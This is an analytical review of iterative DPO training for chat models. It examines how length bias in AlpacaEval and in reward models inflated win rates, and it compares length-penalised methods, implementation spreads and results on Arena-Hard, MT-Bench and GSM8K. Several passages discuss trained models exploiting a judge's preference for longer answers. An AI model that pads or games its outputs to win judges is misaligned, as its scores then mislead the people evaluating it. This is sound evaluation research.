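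In April 2024, Snorkel AI reported in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* that its best-of-16 entry had led its nearest competitor by more than seven points and held its place for over a month. Snorkel AI had suspected at release that AlpacaEval and PairRM both favoured longer answers and that this had encouraged the model to write them, and it now stated this as fact. It opened a GitHub issue asking for scores to take length into account, and Yann Dubois of the AlpacaEval team addressed this in the new version.

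Length control lowered the best-of-16 score from 34.9% to 30.0%. By 9 April the entry had fallen to 12th place. Snorkel AI attributed most of the drop to the change in scoring and part of it to newer models.

The Snorkel model without best-of-16 selection fell from 30.2% on the raw score to 26.4% on the LC score. It scored higher than Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-0314, Mistral Medium, Claude 2 and GPT-4-0613 before length control, but lower than all five after it. The commercial models' short answers contributed at least as much to this reversal as the Snorkel model's long ones, since Claude 3 Opus rose by 11.4 points and GPT-4-0613 by 14.4.

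Dubois and colleagues saw the same pattern across the leaderboard. Proprietary models generally moved up, and the largest falls were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or similar methods. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. Developers could have done this unintentionally if their reward models had the same preference.

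Results from best-of-16 selection make it less clear that PairRM simply favours longer answers. Wu and colleagues list scores for three models with and without this selection.

| Model | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 14.72 → 17.94 | 17.11 → 22.45 | 1,676 → 1,529 |
| Snorkel model | 30.22 → 34.86 | 26.39 → 29.97 | 2,736 → 2,616 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 31.02 → 34.94 | 28.53 → 32.13 | 2,163 → 2,174 |

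PairRM's chosen answers are 9% shorter than usual for the base model, 4% shorter for the Snorkel model and almost unchanged for SPPO, which suggests that PairRM does not mainly reward length. Different sampling settings may account for some of this. PairRM's top choices could also be of ordinary length while its bottom choices are very short, in which case training on the pairs would still push the model towards longer answers. Liu and colleagues point to DPO itself as another source of length, describing verbosity as a common problem with the method that gets worse over repeated rounds.

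Using PairRM to select among the base model's answers, without any training, raised its LC win rate by 5.3 points, which is 58% of the LC gain from three rounds of DPO. Selection raised the raw score by 3.2 points, compared with 15.5 for DPO. Much of what training added beyond selection was therefore a raw gain that came with longer answers. Training still has a practical advantage, because the trained model needs to write only one answer per prompt.

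### Three implementations of iterative DPO on Mistral

Snorkel AI, Wu and colleagues, and He and colleagues all applied iterative DPO to the same base model, using the same reward model and the same three-way split of 64,000 prompts. The last two did so as a baseline for their own methods. He and colleagues give the number of prompts per round as about 2,000 in one place and 20,000 in another, but only the larger figure fits the three-way split.

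| Implementation | Round | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | 3 | 30.22 | 26.39 | 2,736 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 20.44 | 23.81 | 1,723 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | 24.46 | 24.23 | 2,028 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | 23.39 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| He and colleagues | 1 | 30.71 | 25.35 | 2,369 |
| He and colleagues | 2 | 32.54 | 26.92 | 2,529 |
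| He and colleagues | 3 | 37.64 | 29.95 | 2,736 |

After three rounds, the highest and lowest LC win rates are 7.65 points apart. That is well above the sampling-error threshold of about 4.5 points, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the spread. A difference in skill or resources is not an obvious explanation either, because Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu co-wrote both the paper with the lowest score and the one with the highest.

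The amount of training may matter. He and colleagues took their models from the first pass through the data in round one, the third in round two and the fourth in round three. Wu and colleagues used the first pass in every round for SPPO and say they selected their DPO models in a matching way. However, the two papers' results already differ after round one, when both groups used a single pass. He and colleagues' model wrote answers about 650 characters longer and had a raw win rate 10.3 points higher, but its LC win rate was only 1.5 points higher. Other training settings, such as the learning rate or $\beta$, must have changed how far the model moved from its starting point, and at this stage the extra movement mostly made its answers longer.

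The teams could not have used PairRM to predict which implementation would score higher on AlpacaEval. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare the Snorkel model with their own third-round DPO model, the Snorkel model won 49.6% of the comparisons, effectively a tie. On AlpacaEval, it was ahead by 6.8 raw points and 4.1 LC points. The third round of their DPO run also beat the second in 60.8% of PairRM comparisons, while both AlpacaEval scores went down. Wu and colleagues chose their settings using PairRM, so their DPO baseline could easily be weaker than the recipe allows, although the same risk applies to their SPPO models.

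The spread among iterative DPO results makes it hard to interpret the advantage of a new loss function. SPPO's LC win rate of 28.53% is 6.2 points higher than that of the DPO model Wu and colleagues trained for comparison and 2.1 points higher than the Snorkel model's, but 1.4 points lower than that of He and colleagues' DPO model. Whether SPPO appears to beat iterative DPO therefore depends on whose DPO model it is compared with. SPPO does seem to get a similar result with fewer words, since its answers are on average 573 characters shorter than those of He and colleagues' model.

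He and colleagues' own method, accelerated preference optimization (APO), claims a smaller advantage. It adds a momentum step between rounds. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the trained weights at the end of two successive rounds, with the base model's weights as $\theta_0$, the next round starts from

$$\theta_{t+1}+\alpha\,(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

so the model moves a further fraction $\alpha$ along the line from one round's result to the next, without any new data. After three rounds, APO reached an LC win rate of 31.73%, compared with 29.95% for the team's iterative DPO. The difference of 1.78 points is about the size of the standard error of a single score, and less than a quarter of the spread between implementations of plain DPO.

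Small changes to $\alpha$ moved the score by more than that. He and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, and the LC win rates after the first round were 27.41%, 25.30%, 28.23%, 24.40%, 25.52% and 26.57%, respectively. Nothing in the method explains why the score would rise and fall like this, so much of the variation is probably noise. They used 0.3, which scored highest, and kept it for the second round. If they chose it because of that score, the choice would slightly favour APO, because the final comparison used the same test.

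The momentum step also shows that answer length was closely tied to the direction of training. This step moves the model further in that direction without training it on more examples. Applied after the first round with $\alpha=0.3$, it lengthened the answers from 2,369 to 2,640 characters and raised the raw win rate by 5.0 points and the LC win rate by 2.9 points.

Teams also choose which version of a model to publish. Dong and colleagues say they could reach an LC win rate of 44.84%, but with a significant drop on academic benchmarks. They chose the version they released by having people evaluate its answers to randomly chosen prompts. A team that selected only by AlpacaEval could have reported the higher figure with the same or a similar recipe.

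An advantage of one or two LC points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, unless it persists across repeated training runs with equally well-tuned baselines. The evidence that iterative DPO improves the LC score is stronger, since all seven models in the table score 5.2 to 12.8 points above the base model's 17.11%.

### Self-Rewarding and EVOLVE

Self-Rewarding, a method that Meta and New York University published in January 2024, uses the chat model itself instead of a separate reward model. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, writes several answers, grades them and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Over three versions, its raw win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%, while its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Wu et al. and He et al. both list these results without LC scores.

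The win rate doubled as the answers more than doubled in length, so the raw figures alone are weak evidence of better quality. The first version's answers were about half as long as the reference answers and the last version's were a quarter longer, so a length correction would probably raise the first score and lower the last. Corrections for other models give a rough estimate of the effect. If the correction changes the first version's odds of winning by the same factor as for the Mistral or openchat base model, and the last version's by the same factor as for the Snorkel model, the gain shrinks from 10.5 points to between 3 and 6. The correction varies so much between models that the true figure could lie well outside that range.

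Reported scores are much higher for later iterative methods, though some depend on extra computation when the model answers. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B both to answer prompts and to improve its own earlier answers. Their method, EVOLVE, adds a loss for improving answers to the ordinary DPO loss. After training on existing UltraFeedback pairs, the model writes four successive versions of its answer to each new prompt, and a separate reward model scores them to form new training pairs. The team ran two such rounds, with 5,000 and 10,000 prompts.

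| Model | Raw, single answer (%) | LC, single answer (%) | Raw, after three revisions (%) | LC, after three revisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVOLVE, before preference training | 15.5 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| EVOLVE, round 2 | 46.8 | 45.0 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| Iterative DPO baseline, round 2 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 34.5 |

EVOLVE's headline LC win rate of 62.3% is for answers that the model has revised three times. Its single answers score 45.0%. Zeng and colleagues compare the 62.3% favourably with GPT-4o, which Liu and colleagues list at 57.5%. Storm-7B with best-of-64 selection may be a fairer comparison for the revised answers, because it also uses extra computation on each prompt. In 2024 it reached an LC win rate of 61.6% and a raw win rate of 63.0%, with answers averaging 2,340 characters.

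EVOLVE's raw and LC win rates are within two points, which usually means that its answers are about as long as the reference answers. The rates can also be this close when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer and the length correction becomes unreliable. Zeng and colleagues do not report average lengths alongside these scores, so it is unclear which explanation applies.

For the iterative DPO baseline, revision lowered the raw win rate by 5.7 points but left the LC win rate almost unchanged. The revised answers were probably shorter, so the length correction offset the drop. EVOLVE improved on both scores when it revised, so its advantage in this setting does not depend on the correction. For single answers, EVOLVE beat the baseline by 10.9 LC points. This exceeds the 7.65-point spread among the Mistral implementations by only about 3 points, a much less impressive figure than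 the headline score.

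## Experiments that vary only the pressure towards length

Published models differ in base model, prompts and reward model, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of length alone. Several teams instead trained the same model more than once, changing only how strongly the training favoured long answers. If the AlpacaEval gains came mainly from length, they should shrink when training no longer makes the answers longer.

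### How DPO makes answers longer

Small length differences in the training pairs can lead a model to write much longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran single-round DPO on Pythia 2.8B with human preferences over dialogue responses and Reddit summaries. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the dialogue set and the rejected ones 75.7, while the averages for the summaries were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as either kind, and a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

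A gap of three or four tokens doesn't obviously lead to a doubling. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho(y)$, which is the score that a DPO-trained model's own probabilities assign to an answer. This score had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but on answers the trained model wrote, length explained 30–46% of its variance (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). The training data contain few answers as long as the model's, so they do little to correct a score that keeps rising with length.

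DPO can extrapolate other features in the same way. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. With the preferences reversed, it wrote 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, 6.1. DPO had taught the model the direction of the difference between the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three-heading answers moved the model towards the number in the examples, lowering the count to 4.4.

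Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different explanation, based on the loss itself. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which makes long answers much less probable than short ones. The ratio, in magnitude, of the DPO loss's slope with respect to the preferred answer's probability, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to its slope with respect to the rejected answer's probability, $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, is $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. This ratio is huge when the preferred answer is much longer, and they conclude that training then mostly promotes that answer. When the preferred answer is shorter, training mostly suppresses the long rejected answer and does little for the short one.

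This argument depends on measuring the slopes in raw probabilities. The loss uses log-probabilities, and the two slopes with respect to those are equal and opposite whatever the lengths of the answers. Length still matters, because a log-probability is a sum over tokens and a longer answer contributes more terms to each update. But the formula alone doesn't show that DPO must favour long answers.

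Park and colleagues also tracked answer length during training. On the dialogue data, plain DPO nearly doubled it within the first tenth of an epoch, and the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. With a length penalty, the win rate kept rising over two full epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. They suggest that plain DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features.

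### The length-penalised loss

Liu and colleagues used this penalty to train Storm-7B. Let $m=\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)$ be the preference margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss. With $|y|$ as the number of tokens in an answer, the penalised loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\bigr)$$

The plus sign results from penalizing length. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward before solving for the best model, so the exact solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Rearranging gives a reward of $\beta\log\rho(y)+\alpha|y|$, plus a constant that cancels between the two answers. If the preferred answer is longer, the length term accounts for part of its lead, and the model's probabilities have to account for less of it.

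Liu and colleagues set $\alpha=0.02$, so a difference of 50 tokens changes the sum inside $\sigma$ by 1. At the start of each round, the model and its reference are identical and $m=0$. The table shows the effect on three pairs.

| Preferred answer | Length term | Weight in the first update | Margin $m$ at which the loss is 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens longer | +1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
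| 50 tokens shorter | −1 | 0.73 | 2 |

A pair in which the shorter answer is preferred starts with 2.7 times the weight of a pair in which the longer one is preferred. Training still raises the probability of good long answers, but the updates are weaker and stop sooner. Under the penalty, an answer 50 tokens longer needs a reward one unit higher to offset the extra length. In the preference model behind DPO, an answer with a one-unit higher reward wins 73% of comparisons.

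### The Storm-7B ablation

Liu and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The two iterative versions use the same $\beta$ in each round, and neither has a length penalty in the first round, so their training first differs in the second round.

| Version | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Single-round DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
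| Iterative DPO, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with penalty (Storm-7B) | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Iterative DPO without a length penalty scored 27.2 raw points and 15.9 LC points higher than single-round DPO, but its answers grew to about 5,600 characters. With the penalty, the answers did not grow, the raw gain was nearly three quarters as large, and the LC gain rose to 20.9 points.

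The penalty's own effect on the LC score is less certain. The two iterative versions differ by 5.0 points, just above the gap of about 4.9 that would be significant for scores near 50% if the errors were independent. Each version also seems to come from a single training run.

The unpenalised model's LC win rate of 45.5% is hard to reconcile with its answers. Asked why the moon is visible during the day, it lists six factors, largely repeats them in a second list, and then summarises everything in a third. Its answer about teaching French to a cat runs until the token limit cuts it off. The correction took only 12 points off this model's raw score, compared with 31 points off GPT-4 Preview's when that model wrote answers about 2.5 times its usual length in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Storm-7B's unpenalised answers are 2.7 times the reference length, so the regression has few answers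 near the reference length, and 45.5% could be much too high or much too low.

Liu and colleagues give the unpenalised model's LC win rate as "12%" in their text but 45.5% in their table. The table's figure is 12.1 points below the raw win rate of 57.6%, so in the text they probably reported the gap by mistake.

The penalty made the answers shorter but did not make them reliable. Storm-7B's answer about the moon has only one list, but it still describes the full moon as highly visible in the daytime, which is wrong because a full moon rises at about sunset.

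On Arena-Hard, single-round DPO scored higher than both iterative versions. Its lead of 1.4 points over Storm-7B is within sampling error, and its lead of 4.0 over the unpenalised version is below the threshold of about 5 points that applies if the errors are independent. These differences are too small to show that iteration made the model worse at hard prompts. But the two further rounds, which added 16 to 21 LC points on AlpacaEval, produced no measurable gain on Arena-Hard.

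The order changes again on MT-Bench, where only the penalised version scores above the base model. MT-Bench separates models poorly, so the penalised version's 0.6-point lead over the unpenalised one is only modest support for the penalty.

### The RLHFlow ablation and the drop on Arena-Hard

Dong and colleagues applied a penalty at a different stage. They left the DPO loss alone and changed the reward that ranks the sampled answers:

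$$\tilde r(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-0.001\times(\text{number of characters in }y)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score from their reward model, so 1,000 extra characters lower the reward by one unit. The penalty affects training only by changing which answers to each prompt are selected as best and worst. In a third run, they replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, whose scores correlate more strongly with length, and used no penalty.

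The table also includes three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Liu, Bai and colleagues, who tested a single-round method called LD-DPO. It reduces the influence of the extra tokens in the longer answer of each pair. If the shorter answer has 200 tokens, the method raises the probability of each token after the 200th in the longer answer to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a power of 0 ignores the extra tokens.

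| Model | Average length on Arena-Hard | LC win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow model | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| RLHFlow recipe with length penalty | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| RLHFlow recipe with UltraRM-13B | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 470 | 38.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO | 560 | 40.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LD-DPO | 485 | 44.0 | 28.0 |

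The lengths in the lower half are in tokens. Dong and colleagues do not state their unit, but it is probably also tokens, since the values are similar. Scores are comparable only within each half. Liu, Bai and colleagues used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With that judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate was 38.3%, compared with 22.9% on the public leaderboard.

In the RLHFlow experiment, the length penalty shortened the answers by 42%. The LC win rate rose by 6.8 points and the Arena-Hard score fell by 7.0. Sampling error would not easily explain either change. Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard favours long answers and needs a length-controlled version. They also note that the UltraRM-13B run, which gave the longest answers, scored higher on Arena-Hard than the penalised run. That difference is only 2.2 points and could be chance.

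Another possible explanation is that hard prompts need longer answers. A model trained to write shorter answers may leave out a step or a piece of code, and the judge would be right to give it a lower score. AlpacaEval would hide this loss because its prompts are short and easy.

Neither reading fits these results in its simplest form. If Arena-Hard rewarded length as such, the UltraRM-13B run should have come first, but it scored 4.8 points below the RLHFlow model. Storm-7B's unpenalised version should also have beaten the penalised one. It scored 2.6 points lower, though answers that hit the token limit may have contributed. LD-DPO's answers were 13% shorter than ordinary DPO's, with no loss on Arena-Hard, so hard prompts did not require all the length that DPO added, and the judge did not reward the extra length.

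The LD-DPO result doesn't establish what happened in the RLHFlow run, where the relative cut in length was three times as large. At 382, the penalised answers are shorter than those of every other model in the table. They may have lost necessary content, or the judge may have undervalued their brevity. The model's scores on six academic tests each changed by less than two points, so it had not lost its general abilities, but those tests can't show whether its longer explanations were still complete. Finding out would require human verdicts on the Arena-Hard answers or comparisons with references of similar length.

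The two tests give conflicting estimates of what iterative DPO achieved. A team would choose the penalised model if it used only AlpacaEval's LC score, but reject it if it used only Arena-Hard.

### Length-balanced pairs from the model's own reward

Both penalties so far have a strength that the researchers set by hand. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, let the data set it. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through DPO and uses that model's implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. One round works as follows:

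1. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. Each answer gets a score of $\beta\log\rho(y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is now its length in characters.
3. A search finds the $\alpha$ at which the top-scoring and bottom-scoring answers are equally long on average.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, mixed with some of the original preference data.

Without the penalty, the preferred answers were 1,031 characters longer on average than the rejected ones. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that the implicit reward follows length when a model scores its own answers. With $\alpha=0.023$, the preferred answers were 21 characters shorter on average.

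After two rounds, the LC win rate of Zephyr-7B-beta rose from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of a Llama-3-8B model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Continuing DPO on the original pairs raised the Llama model's LC win rate to only 21.0% after the second round and lowered Zephyr's to 5.0%.

Balanced pairs did not necessarily keep the answers from getting longer. The Llama model's raw win rate went from 2.7 points below its LC win rate before training to 3.4 points above it afterwards, which suggests that its answers had become longer than the reference answers.

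Chen and colleagues also trained Zephyr for one round each with no penalty, the balancing penalty, and twice the balancing penalty. Before this training, Zephyr had an LC win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%.

| Share of original pairs | Penalty | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| None | Balancing | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
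| None | Doubled | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| Half | None | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
| Half | Balancing | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
| Half | Doubled | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

In the first row, training only on the model's own unbalanced pairs raised the raw win rate by 4.7 points but the LC win rate by only 0.6. Length seems to account for most of the raw gain here. Balancing the pairs then made the answers 461 characters shorter and raised the raw win rate by another 3.9 points. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain that rise, because it would have worked against the balanced model.

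When the training data included half of the original pairs, balancing raised the LC score by 3.1 points and lowered the raw score by 1.4, both changes small enough to be due to chance. The original pairs have almost no length bias, so including them had probably balanced the data partly already.

In the rows with a doubled penalty, the penalty reverses the length bias rather than removing it more thoroughly. Suppose reward and length follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $c$, each measured in standard deviations, and the score is the reward minus $k$ times the length. The covariance between score and length is $c-k$, so at $k=c$ the preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. At $k=2c$ the covariance is $-c$, and the variance of the score is the same as with no penalty. The preferred answers are then shorter than the rejected ones, on average, by exactly as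 much as they were longer without the penalty.

The results match this model well, although actual rewards and lengths will fit it only roughly. When training used only the language model's own pairs, the LC win rate was 13.3% with pressure towards length, 14.4% with pressure towards brevity, and 18.9% with balanced pairs. A strong length signal in either direction seems to displace other things the language model could have learned from the same pairs. LD-DPO shows a similar pattern. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it worked best with a power of 0.5, and scores fell as the power moved towards either extreme, where the method becomes ordinary DPO or removes the surplus tokens completely.

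### Other effects of a length penalty

These experiments hold the base model, prompts and reward model fixed, so they are a fairly good test of whether the gains depend on answers getting longer. In Storm-7B and DICE, large gains remained when answers grew much less or not at all. The experiments provide weaker evidence about why a penalised model scores better, because the penalty also changes other parts of the training.

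Length control changes which answers the model learns from. In the RLHFlow and DICE recipes, the answer with the highest penalised score may not be the one the reward model rated best. Under the same normal model, balancing the pairs for length multiplies the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the correlation between reward and length. For UltraRM-13B, with a correlation of 0.19, the gap shrinks by only 2%. If length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward, as Park and colleagues found for the implicit reward, the gap would shrink by 16–27%. These changes compound over several rounds.

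A length penalty can also limit how far the model moves from its starting point. In Park and colleagues' long dialogue run, the penalised model ended with less than 40% of the unpenalised model's divergence, so some of its advantage could come from having changed less. Another of their comparisons suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They compared penalised models with unpenalised ones that wrote equally long answers because a large $\beta$ kept them close to the starting point. The penalised models had moved further, yet GPT-4 judged them the winners up to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries.

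None of these designs changes the judge's preferences about anything other than length. The two models that DICE started from, like Storm-7B's reward model, had been trained on GPT-4's judgments, in their case the ratings in UltraFeedback. A length penalty does not remove any other preferences they share with the judge.

Starling-RM-34B gave an average reward of −6.57 to the two top-ranked answers from Nectar, which served as Storm-7B's first training pairs. It gave the model's own samples higher average rewards, −5.28 in the second round and −4.31 in the third. Storm-7B may have overtaken the systems that wrote the Nectar answers, or it may have learned to produce the features that the reward model scores highly. The length penalty can't distinguish between these explanations.

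DICE offers a partial check because Chen and colleagues used Mistral Large, a model from a different developer, as the judge for Arena-Hard. Zephyr's length-controlled score rose from 10.2% to 18.5%, and the Llama model's rose from 22.3% to 39.1%. At least some of the gain carried over to another judge and to harder prompts, although two language models may have similar biases.

### The same answers with different labels

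Geng and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the labels. They collected about 265,000 pairs, each with one answer from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and one from the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In one version of the data, the larger model's answer was always the preferred one. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the preferred answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Geng and colleagues then used single-round DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, on each version separately.

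The two trained models had similar averages over 11 benchmarks, 63.4 with the size labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. The exception was AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and had a noticeably lower LC win rate. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o favoured longer answers when labelling and that the length correction then penalised the trained model for its longer answers.

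The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the 200 characters may reflect a slight preference for shorter answers in the size labels as well as GPT-4o's preferences. The larger Qwen model's answers averaged 709 tokens, compared with 777 for the smaller model, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The second half would explain only a small drop, since length control lowers the Snorkel model's score by only 3.8 points for nearly 700 extra characters. If the model trained on GPT-4o's labels also had a lower raw win rate, that would need another explanation.

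The size-labelled model may be more informative about the wider question. Its LC win rate rose from 12.2% to 36.1%, although no judge or reward model had ranked its training pairs and the preferred answers were shorter on average. The 3B model that wrote those answers scored 17.8%, about half as much. The Qwen models' own training may have given the larger one a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Still, a large length-controlled gain required neither longer preferred answers nor labels from a model resembling the judge.

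## Results on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and tasks with known answers

A model that has improved in general should also score higher on prompts harder than AlpacaEval's, under other scoring rules, and on questions with known answers. The iterative DPO models all improved on Arena-Hard, though by very different amounts. Some hardly changed on MT-Bench, and several got worse at school mathematics.

### Scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

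Each cell gives the starting model's score and then the trained model's.

| Trained model | AlpacaEval LC win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel model | 17.11 → 26.39 | 12.6 → 20.7 | 7.51 → 7.58 |
| The SPPO team's iterative DPO, round 3 | 17.11 → 22.30 | not reported | 7.51 → 7.09 |
| SPPO on Mistral, round 3 | 17.11 → 28.53 | 12.6 → 23.3 | 7.51 → 7.59 |
| RLHFlow model | 10.2 → 31.3 | 5.6 → 29.1 | 7.69 → 8.46 |
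| Storm-7B | 17.7 → 50.5 | 13.0 → 20.7 | 6.59 → 7.02 |

Wu and colleagues, an outside group, tested the released Snorkel weights, while the RLHFlow and Storm-7B teams tested their own models. Storm-7B's MT-Bench scores are not comparable with the others because its judge, GPT-4 Preview, seems to be stricter. That judge gave openchat, Storm-7B's base model, 6.59, whereas Dong and colleagues list the same model at 7.8.

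A point on Arena-Hard is also not the same size as a point on AlpacaEval, because the models face a different opponent on each test. Odds get round this. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired contests, a model of strength $s$ beats an opponent of strength $c$ with probability $P$, where

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=e^{s-c}$$

If training raises $s$ by $\delta$, it multiplies the odds of winning against any opponent by $e^{\delta}$. So if each chat model had the same strength on all prompts, both tests would show the same factor. The comparison is approximate because Arena-Hard gives decisive verdicts extra weight.

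The Snorkel model's LC score on AlpacaEval rose by a factor of 1.7 and its Arena-Hard score by 1.8, while its raw AlpacaEval score rose by 2.5. SPPO's LC score rose by a factor of 1.9 and its Arena-Hard score by 2.1. For these two models, the LC score was a fair guide to the gain on harder prompts.

Storm-7B's odds rose by a factor of 4.7 on AlpacaEval but only 1.7 on Arena-Hard, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. It scores 24 LC points higher than the Snorkel model on AlpacaEval, yet the two tie at 20.7% on Arena-Hard. The RLHFlow model's odds rose more on Arena-Hard (by a factor of 6.9) than on AlpacaEval (4.0), though the Arena-Hard factor is imprecise because the model's starting score there was very low.

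The MT-Bench results are harder to interpret because the test has only 80 questions. If a model's scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of about two points, its average has a standard error of about 0.2. The Snorkel model's rise of 0.07 is then no evidence of improvement, while the RLHFlow model's rise of 0.77 is clear.

On MT-Bench, Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO model fell from its base model's 7.51 to 7.02 in the first round of training, then rose to 7.06 and 7.09 in the next two. By the third round, its score on opening questions was down from 7.78 to 7.49, and its score on follow-up questions was down from 7.25 to 6.69. Snorkel AI trained its model on the same single-turn prompts, and that model's follow-up score rose slightly, so the lack of multi-turn prompts may not explain the larger drop on follow-ups. SPPO also fell in the first round, to 7.21, but then recovered.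 Wu and colleagues say they are not certain why the first-round drop occurred.

### The RLHFlow model's weak starting point

The RLHFlow model has the best results outside AlpacaEval, but it also started lowest. Its starting point was Meta's pretrained Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained on preferences. Meta's chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is a useful comparison because it comes from the same pretrained model and had already been through several kinds of preference training.

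| Model | AlpacaEval LC win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 |
| After single-round DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 |
| After iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 20.6 | 8.16 |

The model gained 23.5 points on Arena-Hard, but the first 15.0 only brought it level with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share is similar on the other two tests, at 12.7 of 21.1 LC points and 0.47 of 0.77 MT-Bench points. Meta's ordinary preference training had therefore also achieved roughly 60% of the improvement, and single-round DPO was enough to reach that level. The other 40% puts the model ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a good chat model of the same size.

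Iterative DPO scored higher than single-round DPO by 8.8 points on LC, 6.7 on Arena-Hard and 0.29 on MT-Bench. The Arena-Hard difference is just above the 5.4 points needed for significance if the errors are independent, and the MT-Bench difference is within the noise. The single-round version was trained on an existing set of preference pairs, so the two versions differ in their data as well as in the number of rounds.

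The model's release page, *Llama-3-8B-SFR-Iterative-DPO-R*, reports that it outperforms the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three tests. Its lead on MT-Bench is 0.07, as small as the Snorkel model's gain over its base.

### School mathematics and other answer-key tests

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose first version combined six tests with answer keys. Five are multiple-choice: ARC (school science), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so the length and format of its usual replies don't affect the score. In the sixth test, GSM8K, the model writes out solutions to school math word problems, and the program checks the final number.

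GSM8K is where the models differ most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel model | 41.93 | – | – | 36.77 |
| The SPPO team's iterative DPO | 41.93 | 40.33 | 39.95 | 32.30 |
| SPPO on Mistral | 41.93 | 43.82 | 44.35 | 42.68 |
| SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.89 | 75.44 | 75.13 | 74.91 |
| Storm-7B | 72.02 | 73.69 | 66.41 | 65.81 |
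| RLHFlow model | 74.2 | – | – | 80.7 |

With 1,319 test problems, a change of about four points is unlikely to be chance. By that standard, three of the four iterative DPO models got worse, and the RLHFlow model got better. The two SPPO models changed little.

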